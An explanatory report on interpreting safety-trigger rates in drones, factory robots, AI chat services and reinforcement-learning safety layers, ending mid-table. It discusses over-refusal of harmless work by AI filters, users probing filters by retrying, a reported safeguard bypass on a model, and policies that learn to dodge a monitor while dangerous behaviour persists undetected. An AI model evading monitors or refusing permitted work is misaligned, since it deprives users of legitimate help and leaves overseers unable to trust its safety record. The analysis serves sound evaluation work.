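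For now, a drone can hover, fly home early or land in an empty field without leaving a public record, as long as it causes no reportable harm. Even an accident may attract little attention. On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while taking off after a delivery, then made a safe contingent landing. Amazon reported the event and the FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. The public learned of it after CNBC obtained a video.

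## Protective stops and human interventions in industrial robots

Counts of protective stops and human interventions in factory robots are easy to confuse. A protective stop halts the robot because a person has come too close. In a human intervention, a worker helps a robot that has failed at its task, for example by jamming a part. Many protective stops may only mean that the robot stands beside a busy walkway, while many interventions suggest that it does its job badly.

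A single event can count as both a human intervention and a protective stop. For example, when a worker reaches in to clear a jam, the safety system may detect the worker's arm and stop the robot.

### How a robot keeps its distance

Robots that work near people without a fence often use speed and separation monitoring. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the system compares it with the distance the robot needs to stop. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes three zones. The robot runs at full speed while people are in the outer zone, slows down when someone enters the middle zone, and stops when someone enters the inner zone.

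A technical specification from 2016, ISO/TS 15066, sets out how to calculate the stopping zone, and the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 refined the calculation. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give this version for a robot that brakes at a constant rate:

*R* = *v* *t*_r + *v*_h (*t*_r + *v*/*a*) + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C*

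*R* is the minimum distance, *v* is the robot's speed, *t*_r is the safety system's reaction time and *a* is the braking deceleration. *v*_h is the person's walking speed, set at 1.6 metres per second. *C* allows for measurement error and for the part of a body that enters the zone before the scanner detects it.

Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and *C* is 0.2 metres. The distances are then:

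| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 0.80 m | 0.48 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Allowance for errors | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.30 m** | **0.78 m** |

The person's walking accounts for most of the distance. The same was true of a laboratory robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019), which took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. A person could walk 0.85 metres in those 0.53 seconds.

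The formula assumes the person walks straight at the robot. Someone only passing by would usually not have been hit, which makes many of these stops nuisance triggers even though the monitor worked as designed.

A faster robot needs a larger safety zone, so more passers-by enter it, and each entry causes a stop and a restart. A slower robot stops less often but takes longer over each part. A factory can therefore reduce its stop count by slowing the robot or moving a walkway, without changing how well the robot works.

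The sensor also affects how long each stop lasts. A light curtain, a row of light beams around the robot, stops the robot when someone crosses it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that if the system tracks the person continuously, the robot can resume once the person has moved far enough away.

### Stops and lost time in factories

Two studies from 2026 measured the effects of protective stops in working factories, but neither reports how many stops there were.

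Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, installed cameras in two companies' robot cells and tracked people's positions over several shifts. Their method replays the recorded paths against different zone sizes and counts the stops each size would have caused, separately for people working at the cell and people passing by. Using this method, they proposed cutting one cell's stopping distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres.

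Productivity in the two cells rose by an average of 9%. Confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the full data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from fewer stops. Two cells are also too few to predict the gain elsewhere.

Unnecessary stops may persist because changing an approved safety zone requires a new risk assessment. Both companies were reluctant to do this, and the researchers could not recruit any others. They cite a German survey in which only 32% of respondents thought it worthwhile to reassess a working cell using data.

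The other study, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), tested a two-armed robot on a motor production line at Neuromeka, the South Korean robot maker that employs the researchers. The robot inserted and soldered cables for 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence, while a laser scanner and a neural network monitored the space around it. The robot halted if an object or person occupied more than 0.1% of the stop zone, and slowed to 70% of normal speed if only the outer zone was occupied.

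The robot repeatedly slowed or stopped as workers approached. They had to load or unload parts about every 12 to 15 minutes, or roughly 21 to 26 times during the run. If the robot slowed or stopped once per visit, it did so four or five times an hour. This is a rough guess, because one visit could trigger several slowdowns or stops, and other people walking past may have triggered more.

The study does estimate the lost time. The researchers recorded the robot and the workers around it while it made ten motors, then replayed the recording under different safety rules. They compared each result with a run that had no safety stops or slowdowns:

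| Safety rule | Increase in production time |
|---|---|
| Neural monitor with fixed zones | 9% |
| Neural monitor with a stop zone that grows as the arm speeds up | 11% |
| Stop when the scanner detects anything within 0.2 metres of the table | 23% |

The workers moved the same way in all three cases, so the differences come from the safety rules. Ten motors take about 26 minutes without interruptions, so the robot would lose about 2.4 minutes under the mildest rule and 6 minutes under the strictest.

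Ten motors are a small sample, and Neuromeka chose the rule it compared its monitor against. The comparison covers lost time but not the times the monitor should have triggered but didn't, and a monitor that failed to detect people would also lose less time. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues describe their monitor as a research prototype without safety certification.

Laboratory studies have found larger effects. In one, cited by Bajrami and colleagues, continuously adjusting the safety zones cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones. That study assumed near-perfect knowledge of the person's position, which is hard to get in a factory where machines and other people block the view.

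To work out the number of stops from the lost time, we also need their average length. Five minutes lost in an hour could be sixty five-second stops or one five-minute stop. A worker would probably find the sixty short stops more annoying, which matters if annoyance leads people to disable the monitor.

### When workers bypass the guards

German accident insurers have twice surveyed safety specialists and others about how often workers bypass machine guards, for example by removing a switch or bridging its contacts. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues reported the first survey in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Bypassing of protective devices on machinery") in 2006. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, published the second in 2024 as *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* ("Current figures on bypassing").

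| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Survey period | 2004 | 2020 to 2022 |
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Sectors | Metalworking | All |
| Estimated extent of bypassing | Almost 37% of protective devices | 27.2% of machines, including 10% permanently |

The lower figure in the second survey doesn't prove that bypassing became less common, because one survey counted devices and the other counted machines. The second also covered more sectors, and its estimate for wood and metalworking was slightly higher, at 29.6%. Both surveys collected estimates instead of inspecting a random sample of machines. The second recruited people partly through trade fairs, seminars and social media, so its respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. Neither survey gives separate figures for robots.

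In the first survey, about 43% of the reasons respondents gave concerned saving time, pressure to work faster or raising output. This doesn't show that frequent stops were the main problem, because a guard can also slow work if it is awkward to open or blocks the view.

Apfeld and colleagues also collected details on 202 machines with bypassed guards. Respondents rated how much each guard hindered work, from 1 for "not at all" to 4 for "very strongly". Interrupting the process scored 1.98 on average and restricting the view of the work scored 2.6, so poor visibility was apparently the bigger problem on these machines. The researchers did not count stops or compare these machines with ones whose guards were intact. The surveys therefore give only indirect support for the plausible idea that frequent stops lead to bypassing, as alarm fatigue would suggest.

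How often workers bypass guards also varies by type of guard. In the second survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers often or constantly bypassed movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. Only 14.9% said this about devices without a physical barrier, such as light beams. DGUV says workers usually find these devices less disruptive. Laser scanners around robots also have no physical barrier, so workers may bypass them less often than the overall figures suggest.

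Respondents linked bypassing to troubleshooting more often than to any other task, at 63.3%. A robot that often jams may therefore create a safety problem even if its monitor works. Each jam brings a worker into the cell, and the monitor then stops the robot when the worker wants to watch it move to find the fault. Making the robot more reliable, or adding a safe slow mode for troubleshooting, could remove much of the reason to disable the monitor.

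About half of respondents (50.8%) said that a supervisor had known of a case of bypassing at their company. Where supervisors tolerated it at least occasionally, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed guards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the second survey, reports that bypassed guards cause an estimated 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

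Bypassing safety scanners also makes stop counts misleading. Suppose a factory has 20 robot cells that each log ten protective stops per shift. If workers disable the scanners on five of them, the total falls from 200 to 150, even though people come just as close to the robots as before. A sudden drop in one cell's stops is a good reason to check its scanner.

### Interventions in one factory run

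Neuromeka's run is unusual because the company published details of the interventions. Two cables came loose after the robot had treated them as fully inserted, and workers repaired both. There were also three pauses: the solder feeder jammed once, and an operator twice forgot to load cables. The rate depends on which of these events count:

| What the count includes | Events | Per hour of operation |
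|---|---|---|
| Repairs of failed insertions | 2 | 0.4 |
| Repairs and the feeder jam | 3 | 0.6 |
| Repairs and all pauses | 5 | 1.0 |
| All of the above and routine loading visits | About 26 to 31 | 5 to 6 |

The last row is the most relevant to a buyer who wants to know how many robots one worker can look after, while an engineer who wants to improve the insertion software would use the first. A person forgot the cables, but the robot could not detect that they were missing, so a measure of reliability should arguably include these cases.

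Five hours is also a short test. With only five events, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 per hour.

The robot did not request help with either loose cable. Its software had briefly detected a full insertion while the cable was vibrating and moved on too early. Workers found the faults during routine quality checks, so a log of the robot's requests for help would have missed both. In about three other cases, the robot failed to insert a cable within the time limit and used an automatic fallback, discarding the cable and trying a new one without human help.

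Each loose cable took about 47 seconds to repair, and the feeder jam took about five minutes. Together, the five events took up roughly 2% of the operating time, much less than the estimated 9% lost to slowing and stopping for people. Better insertion software would therefore save less time than a better arrangement of people and robot.

### Why a success rate is not an intervention rate

Robot companies often publish success rates. The number of failures per hour is the failure rate times the number of attempts per hour. Neuromeka's robot succeeded in 322 of 324 operations, or 99.4%, and made about 63 attempts per hour, so it failed about 0.4 times per hour. A warehouse robot with the same success rate and 600 picks per hour would fail almost four times per hour.

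Failures per hour can differ from interventions per hour because a robot may recover from a failure by itself, and an attempt may count as a success even if a person helped. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* against treating task success as direct evidence of safety. For example, a robot can deliver a part correctly after swinging it too close to someone's head.

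Recent reports on humanoid robots can leave out a lot of information. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts at its car factory with a success rate of 90.2% in March 2026 and 98% by July. In November, two of them completed an eight-hour shift. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) notes that the company reported no malfunctions but declined to disclose how many parts the robots sorted.

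Converting the success rate into failures per shift requires the number of parts each robot handled. If each robot handled one part per minute and the 98% rate still applied, each would fail about ten times in eight hours. A person might have to correct those failures, depending on whether the robot could try again and whether Xiaomi counts a badly sorted part as a malfunction.

AGIBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoids, put six robots in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. Neely reports that they handled 1,730 tasks and that four robots finished the shift. One of the other two walked out of the store after it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin. Two dropouts in 1,730 tasks is one per 865, but this isn't an intervention rate because it leaves out any help that staff gave the robots while they were working. The result is still more informative than a demonstration without failures.

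AGIBOT has proposed a measure called Worken, which multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a human worker. *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments* (O'Shei, 2026) supports the focus on autonomous hours because the time a robot is switched on can include interventions, resets and pauses for overheating. But fleets with the same autonomous hours can have different numbers of interventions, because many short corrections can take as much time as one long repair. Publishing both the hours and the number of interventions would solve this.

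### A low rate from a simulated laboratory

Some research papers use "intervention" for an action by software rather than a person. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates written laboratory safety rules into checks on a robot's proposed actions. For example, if a robot is about to pour acid into a container of bleach, the software can block the action. The intervention rate was at most 0.5% on each task, but all the tests took place in simulation.

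Even a 0.5% rate could mean frequent interventions. The simulated robot takes about 20 control steps per second, so if the rate is per step, the monitor would intervene once every ten seconds on average. Separate interventions might be less frequent, since several consecutive steps could belong to the same event. The rate was 3.2% in a separate stress test that combined a weak policy with a situation designed to cause unsafe behaviour.

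A low rate could also mean that the monitor misses dangers. In another simulated test, Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe scenarios, and the monitors built from their system's translations caught 41. With perfect translations, they would have caught 54. The system had no check for the dangers in the other 16, such as some heat-producing reactions.

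## Blocked and rerouted requests in AI services

Withholding an answer carries none of the physical risks of stopping a car in traffic or cutting a drone's power, so language-model services can use filters that also trigger on requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several trigger rates for its filters. They are hard to compare because some are calculated per conversation, some per request and some per session.

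### From request to answer

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a filter that Anthropic built for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026, Anthropic added a handover to a weaker model, which it explains in a help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The two models' filters may differ in detail, but a request goes through roughly these steps:

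1. The user sends a request. The filter checks it along with everything else the model will read, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.
2. The model starts writing. A very cheap detector, called a linear probe, uses the model's internal activity to score each new piece of text.
3. If that score passes a threshold, a more expensive classifier scores the request and the unfinished answer together.
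4. The system combines the two scores and blocks the rest of the answer if the result is too high.
5. The user gets a refusal or, with Fable 5, usually an answer from one of Anthropic's Opus models and a notice about the switch.
6. The Opus model has its own filter, which may block the request again.

The formula in step 4 is:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Higher scores mean that harm is more likely. Suppose the final threshold is zero and the probe gives a score of 2, which is high enough to run the classifier. If the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the answer continues. If the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the filter blocks the answer.

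In a month-long test, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the filter ultimately flagged 0.05% of requests. The second check therefore cleared about 99% of what it received. A company that counted every second check as a trigger would report a rate about 110 times as high as one that counted only blocks.

When a safety trigger in Anthropic's apps switches a conversation to the Opus model, the conversation stays there until the user changes it back, so one trigger may affect a single answer or many. Changing back can cause another trigger because the original request is still part of the conversation. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 have to set up the switch themselves, and until they do, a blocked request ends in a refusal.

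### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives ten million requests, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests. The table shows three invented settings for the same filter:

| Setting | Nuisance rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
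|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.01% | 90% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Middle | 0.1% | 99% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Strict | 1% | 99.9% | 100,000 | 0.1 |

At the middle setting, the filter blocks about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one, even though it lets 999 of every 1,000 harmless requests through. Moving from the loose setting to the middle one catches nine more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 1,000 for each extra catch. Moving from middle to strict blocks 100,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught.

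With harmful requests this rare, doubling their number would raise the total number of blocks at the middle setting by only about 1%.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Rerouting makes a wide margin easier to accept, because a user whose harmless request is blocked still gets an answer.

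In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four classes. The middle two are "dual use", meaning that the same work can help attackers or defenders:

| Class | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its defences | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
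| Benign | Debugging, or analysing logs | Allow, though some blocks still happen |

If a consultant has a client's permission to test its network, the work is harmless and blocking the request is a nuisance trigger. Anthropic would not call it a false positive, because its system card for Fable 5.1 uses that term only for uses that the classifier is not intended to block. A company's false positive rate can therefore be well below the rate at which it blocks harmless work.

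### Refusals on ordinary traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Anthropic's first filter of this kind on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The filter raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because the count is small, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.23 to 0.59 points. The researchers treated the increase as a measure of excessive refusals. They don't appear to have checked which of the 19 refusals were correct, but most of those conversations were probably harmless, since real requests for help with weapons are rare.

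Anthropic measured the newer filter's rate of 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which the filter scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any. The deployment ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests that the rate fell by almost a factor of eight.

Much of that fall may come from measuring a share of requests instead of a share of conversations. If conversations averaged five requests, and each flagged conversation had one flagged request, 0.05% of requests would be 0.25% of conversations. The old figure also counts only refusals that the filter added, while the new one may include requests that the model would have refused anyway.

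The same paper gives a fairer comparison, with a rate of 0.073% of production traffic for a version of the older design. Compared with that version, the rate fell by about a third. Two experimental designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but Anthropic's final version needed far less computing power and held up better when testers attacked it.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the newer design resists attacks better. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older design's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, but they were not, because testers learn as they go.

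The engineers partly chose these trigger rates. They set the thresholds for several filters so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. If a company always does this, a better filter will miss fewer harmful requests, which attack tests would show, but its published trigger rate will be about the same as a worse filter's.

A shadow deployment also leaves out retries after a block, so the rate in live use could be higher.

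### Fable 5's handovers and their correction

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It published the figure on launch day, so the data probably came from internal use or customers with early access.

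The 5% rate for Fable 5 is a share of sessions, while the 0.05% rate for Sonnet 4.5 is a share of requests, and a session can contain many requests. If sessions averaged 20 requests and each affected session had one trigger, Fable 5's filters would trigger on 0.25% of requests. That would be five times the Sonnet 4.5 rate rather than a hundred times, a plausible difference because Fable 5's filters cover more topics and Anthropic tuned them cautiously.

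Individual users' rates can also differ greatly from the average. At launch, Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist might have triggered the filter in nearly every session and a novelist in almost none. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations were also affected and could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

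Anthropic has changed the filters several times since, first making them stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic suspended the model for all users and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

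The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the extra triggers prevented little harm, though Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass.

In August Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related handovers fell by about 85% in testing. Engineers had rewritten the rules that define harmful and harmless requests, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. A classifier that better separates the two can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones, whereas raising the threshold would have let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers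 on harmful and dual-use research.

The effect on the overall rate depends on what share of handovers concerned biology. An 85% cut in biology handovers would reduce the total by about 43% if they made up half of all handovers, but by less than 9% if they made up a tenth.

At the start of September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced another reduction, this time in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives, and about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. The two figures would match only if nearly every intervention had been a false positive. If 80 of every 100 interventions had been false positives, for example, cutting those by 60% would leave 32 false positives and 20 correct interventions, a 48% drop in the total.

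Part of the reduction came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's filter often blocked, so the trigger rate would have fallen even if the classifier had not become more accurate.

Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5, which probably means the stricter ones from July. If the July change had raised the number of interventions by half, a 60% cut from there would leave it only 40% below the level at launch. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Neither the August nor the September announcement updates the original figure of less than 5% of sessions.

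### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI similarly reroutes high-risk cybersecurity requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its policies and classifiers.

Many users have since complained about blocks on routine system administration, maintenance of their own code and authorised defensive work (Vaughan, 2026). The blocks disproportionately affected security and infrastructure staff, whose ordinary vocabulary resembles an attacker's. The complaints are good evidence that nuisance triggers happen, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because users with no problems rarely write in and Vaughan's list doesn't include the number of requests.

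A bug caused OpenAI's system to flag some Codex users for cyber abuse by mistake, and the company appears to have fixed it. Such a bug raises the trigger rate even if the users, the model and the flagging threshold stay the same.

OpenAI also monitors the traffic of organizations that build products on its models, and acts when suspicious activity passes defined thresholds. Because a single action may follow many suspicious requests, counting actions would give a much lower number than counting requests.

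OpenAI also reroutes some sensitive conversations, such as those that show signs of distress, to models that handle them more safely. It estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but this is not the rate of rerouting. If a router caught 90% of those messages and wrongly rerouted 0.1% of the others, it would reroute about 0.145% of all messages, nearly three times the share that needed it.

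### What platform moderation adds

Social networks and online marketplaces have used automatic filters on a large scale for much longer than AI services have. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how much content they moderate, how accurate their automated tools are and how many decisions they reverse after complaints. A platform's error rate can still mean either the share of harmless posts it removes or the share of its removals that are wrong.

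The difference depends on how common harmful material is. The table applies the middle setting from earlier, with a nuisance rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 99%, to ten million requests for an AI model and ten million posts on a platform where 5% of posts are spam:

| | AI service | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 100 | 500,000 |
| Correct blocks | 99 | 495,000 |
| Wrong blocks | 10,000 | 9,500 |
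| Share of blocks that are wrong | 99% | 1.9% |

The two filters are equally accurate, but the share of their blocks that are wrong ranges from almost all for one to almost none for the other. A low share of wrong removals on a platform is therefore no reason to expect a similarly low share of wrong blocks from a filter against weapons requests.

Appeals miss most errors because many people never notice that a post has disappeared, don't know how to appeal, or find it easier to post again. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 (5%) of them wrongly. If 10% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 1% of the others do, the platform receives 5,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones.

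If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, the platform reverses 5,000 decisions. These reversals make up 0.5% of all removals, which is a tenth of the true error rate. They also make up 34% of appealed decisions, which is almost seven times the true error rate.

Appeals also reveal little about harmful posts that stayed up, because the people who wrote them have no reason to appeal. Other users may report some of those posts, but a private conversation with an AI model usually has no other readers who could report it.

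Complaint counts probably understate errors even more in AI services. Fable 5 users can report a wrong block through a feedback button, but someone whose request was rerouted to an Opus model and who got a decent answer has little reason to use it. Rerouting can therefore reduce complaints without reducing nuisance triggers.

Reviewing a random sample of blocked requests would give a much better estimate of how many blocks are wrong. The same method does not work for harmful requests that the filter misses when these are very rare. At the middle setting, reviewers would have to read about ten million unblocked requests to find one. Developers instead pay people to attack their filters, which measures how hard a filter is to defeat but not how often anyone defeats it in practice.

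### When users probe the filter

A person who wants a harmful answer can try again after every block, whereas a road does not change in response to a car's safety system. A few determined people can therefore produce many triggers. The testers in Cunningham and colleagues' study averaged about 114 attempts per hour.

Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day and blocks 5,000 of them, or 0.05%. Then 100 people start using software to send 1,000 requests a day each, all of which the filter blocks. The service now blocks 105,000 of 10.1 million requests, or about 1.04%. The trigger rate has risen about twentyfold, although ordinary users have noticed no change. If the original 5,000 blocks affected 5,000 different people, the number of people with a blocked request has risen by only 2%. Publishing the share of users affected alongside the share of requests blocked would make this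 kind of attack easy to recognise.

A fall in the rate is just as ambiguous. The filter may have improved, or the company may have banned the attackers. The attackers may also have found a harmful request that gets through and stopped sending the ones that trigger the filter.

Charging for blocked requests can also reduce probing. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic bills for some requests that its filters block before Claude has written anything. This applies to biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Anthropic doesn't bill for such blocks in cybersecurity, so the false positive rate there is presumably higher.

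Engineers widen a filter's safety margin to make it harder to defeat by probing, so it also catches more requests from honest users. Fable 5's first safeguards against building rival language models were invisible. They made Claude less effective at the task without notifying the user, rather than switching models. In a statement reproduced by Willison, a software developer and blogger, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can have a narrower target and very few false positives.

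Users objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic conceded that it had made the wrong trade-off and switched to visible handovers. When a safeguard is invisible, people outside the company can't count how often it triggers, and users can't complain about blocks they don't know about.

According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had estimated that the invisible safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The share could be much larger within those organizations. It would be 30% of their requests if they produced 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they were heavy users and produced 1%.

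The rate can also fall because the people who trigger the filter most often leave the service. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Suppose 2% of a service's users are security specialists who trigger the filter in half of their sessions, and everyone else triggers it in 1% of theirs. If all users have the same number of sessions, the overall rate is about 2%. If half of the specialists leave, the rate drops to about 1.5%, even though the filter hasn't changed.

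Trusted access programmes can also lower the block rate without any improvement in the filter. Anthropic and OpenAI both let vetted security professionals use models with fewer restrictions, which takes some of the most frequently blocked people out of the general figures. With separate rates for vetted and general users, readers could tell whether a drop came from a better filter or from users moving into these programmes.

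Companies could also run each new version of a filter on the same stored sample of ordinary conversations. The users in the sample can't leave, retry or adapt, so any change in the rate has to come from the filter. The sample would gradually become outdated as people found new uses for the models, and it would contain none of the latest attacks.

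## What a trigger rate reveals about the policy underneath

People usually look up a trigger rate to judge how good the primary policy is. When a car's fallback acts often, it may mean that the car drives badly, but only if several other things are equal.

A better policy lowers *p*, the chance of a demand, in the trigger rate formula *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. A difference between two rates therefore reflects the policies only if both systems faced equally hard situations, both monitors had the same detection rate (*s*) and nuisance rate (*f*), and both operators counted triggers by the same rule. Nuisance triggers must also be rare compared with demands, or they can hide even a tenfold difference between policies, as they did for systems A and B earlier.

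### What else can move the rate

Harder surroundings can raise the trigger rate even when the policy hasn't changed, which is one possible explanation for Nuro's jump in 2025. A new reporting rule can also change the rate immediately, as California's did when it stopped counting precautionary takeovers.

The choice of monitor can matter even more. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained policies to dock a simulated spacecraft with another one. In one of their training methods, the policy practised without a safety layer and lost points for breaking a speed limit. The researchers tested policies trained this way with four different safety layers, then with the layers off:

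| Safety layer | Steps with an intervention, per flight | Steps over a limit with the layer off, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to a backup at the edge of a precomputed safe region | 0 | 0.9 |
| Switches to a backup after simulating the backup's path | 0 | 0.9 |
| Adjusts the action, using a precomputed safe region | 62 | 1.3 |
| Adjusts the action, using a simulated backup path | 724 | 1.3 |

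The policies were about equally safe on their own, yet the average number of interventions per flight ranged from zero to 724. Flights with the layer that intervened most also averaged 724 steps, so it intervened on every step. Only 3% of those flights docked successfully, compared with 80% when the layer was off. That layer intervened on practically every step however the researchers had trained the policy, so the layer itself was probably at fault.

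A fallback that works against the task can also keep the rate high. Cao and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to a target. The fallback always steered the cart towards the centre of the track. When the target was also at the centre, interventions became rarer as training went on, but when the target was 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps.

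### When few triggers are bad news

A policy with a low trigger rate can still miss dangers, as another of Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments suggests. The safety layer intervened on only 0.6 steps per flight, but with the layer off, the spacecraft broke a limit on about 30. This may be because a single early correction prevented a long violation.

The layer seems to have missed nearly all the violations. The scoring system deducted at least 0.1 points for each step over the speed limit, so preventing 30 such steps should have raised the score by about 3 points. But the average score was −3.12 with the layer on and −3.10 with it off.

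A low rate can also result from training the policy to avoid triggering the fallback. If developers penalise every trigger, the policy learns to avoid whatever the monitor detects. This makes the system safer if the monitor detects all the dangers, but otherwise the policy may learn dangerous behaviour that the monitor misses.

Suppose a robot gets into 100 dangerous situations a month and its monitor catches 90 of them. Training the policy with a penalty for triggers then cuts them to five a month, a 94% drop that could have two explanations. If the policy has learned to avoid the danger itself, about 15 dangerous situations remain each month, and the monitor misses ten of them. But if half of the 85 situations that no longer cause triggers still happen in a form the monitor can't detect, about 57 remain, and the monitor misses 52 of them.

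### How a policy comes to lean on its fallback

Many robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and becomes more likely to choose the ones that score well. Engineers sometimes keep the fallback on during training so that the robot can explore safely. If the policy proposes driving into a wall, the fallback brakes, and the robot may still reach its goal. The run then gets a high score despite the dangerous proposal, so training does little to reduce such proposals.

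The fallback can also hide information needed to improve the policy. Cao and colleagues explain that when a fallback completely replaces an action, many different unsafe proposals lead to the same result. A proposed action that would hit a wall at 1 metre per second would score the same as one that would hit it at 5, so the score gives the learning algorithm no information about which is closer to being safe.

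*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways to combine a safety filter with learning. Engineers can add the filter only at deployment, but then the policy may never learn to be safe. They can filter actions during training, which makes exploration safer but may leave the policy reliant on the filter. They can also include the filter's corrections in the score, so the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

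A system that relies heavily on its fallback may perform well, but its performance is weak evidence that its learned policy is good. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the safety layer intervened on 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved like a standard hand-designed controller.

### Removing the safety layer

Hamilton and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether policies become dependent on a safety layer. They trained 880 policies, using two learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each set-up, then tested each policy 100 times.

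The simplest task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. In the two- and three-dimensional docking tasks, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target. It had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second, while obeying a speed limit that fell as it approached.

These are the success rates for one of the algorithms, PPO, with a layer that simulates its backup's path and switches to the backup when necessary:

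| Task | Training | Layer on | Layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | With the layer | 100% | 100% |
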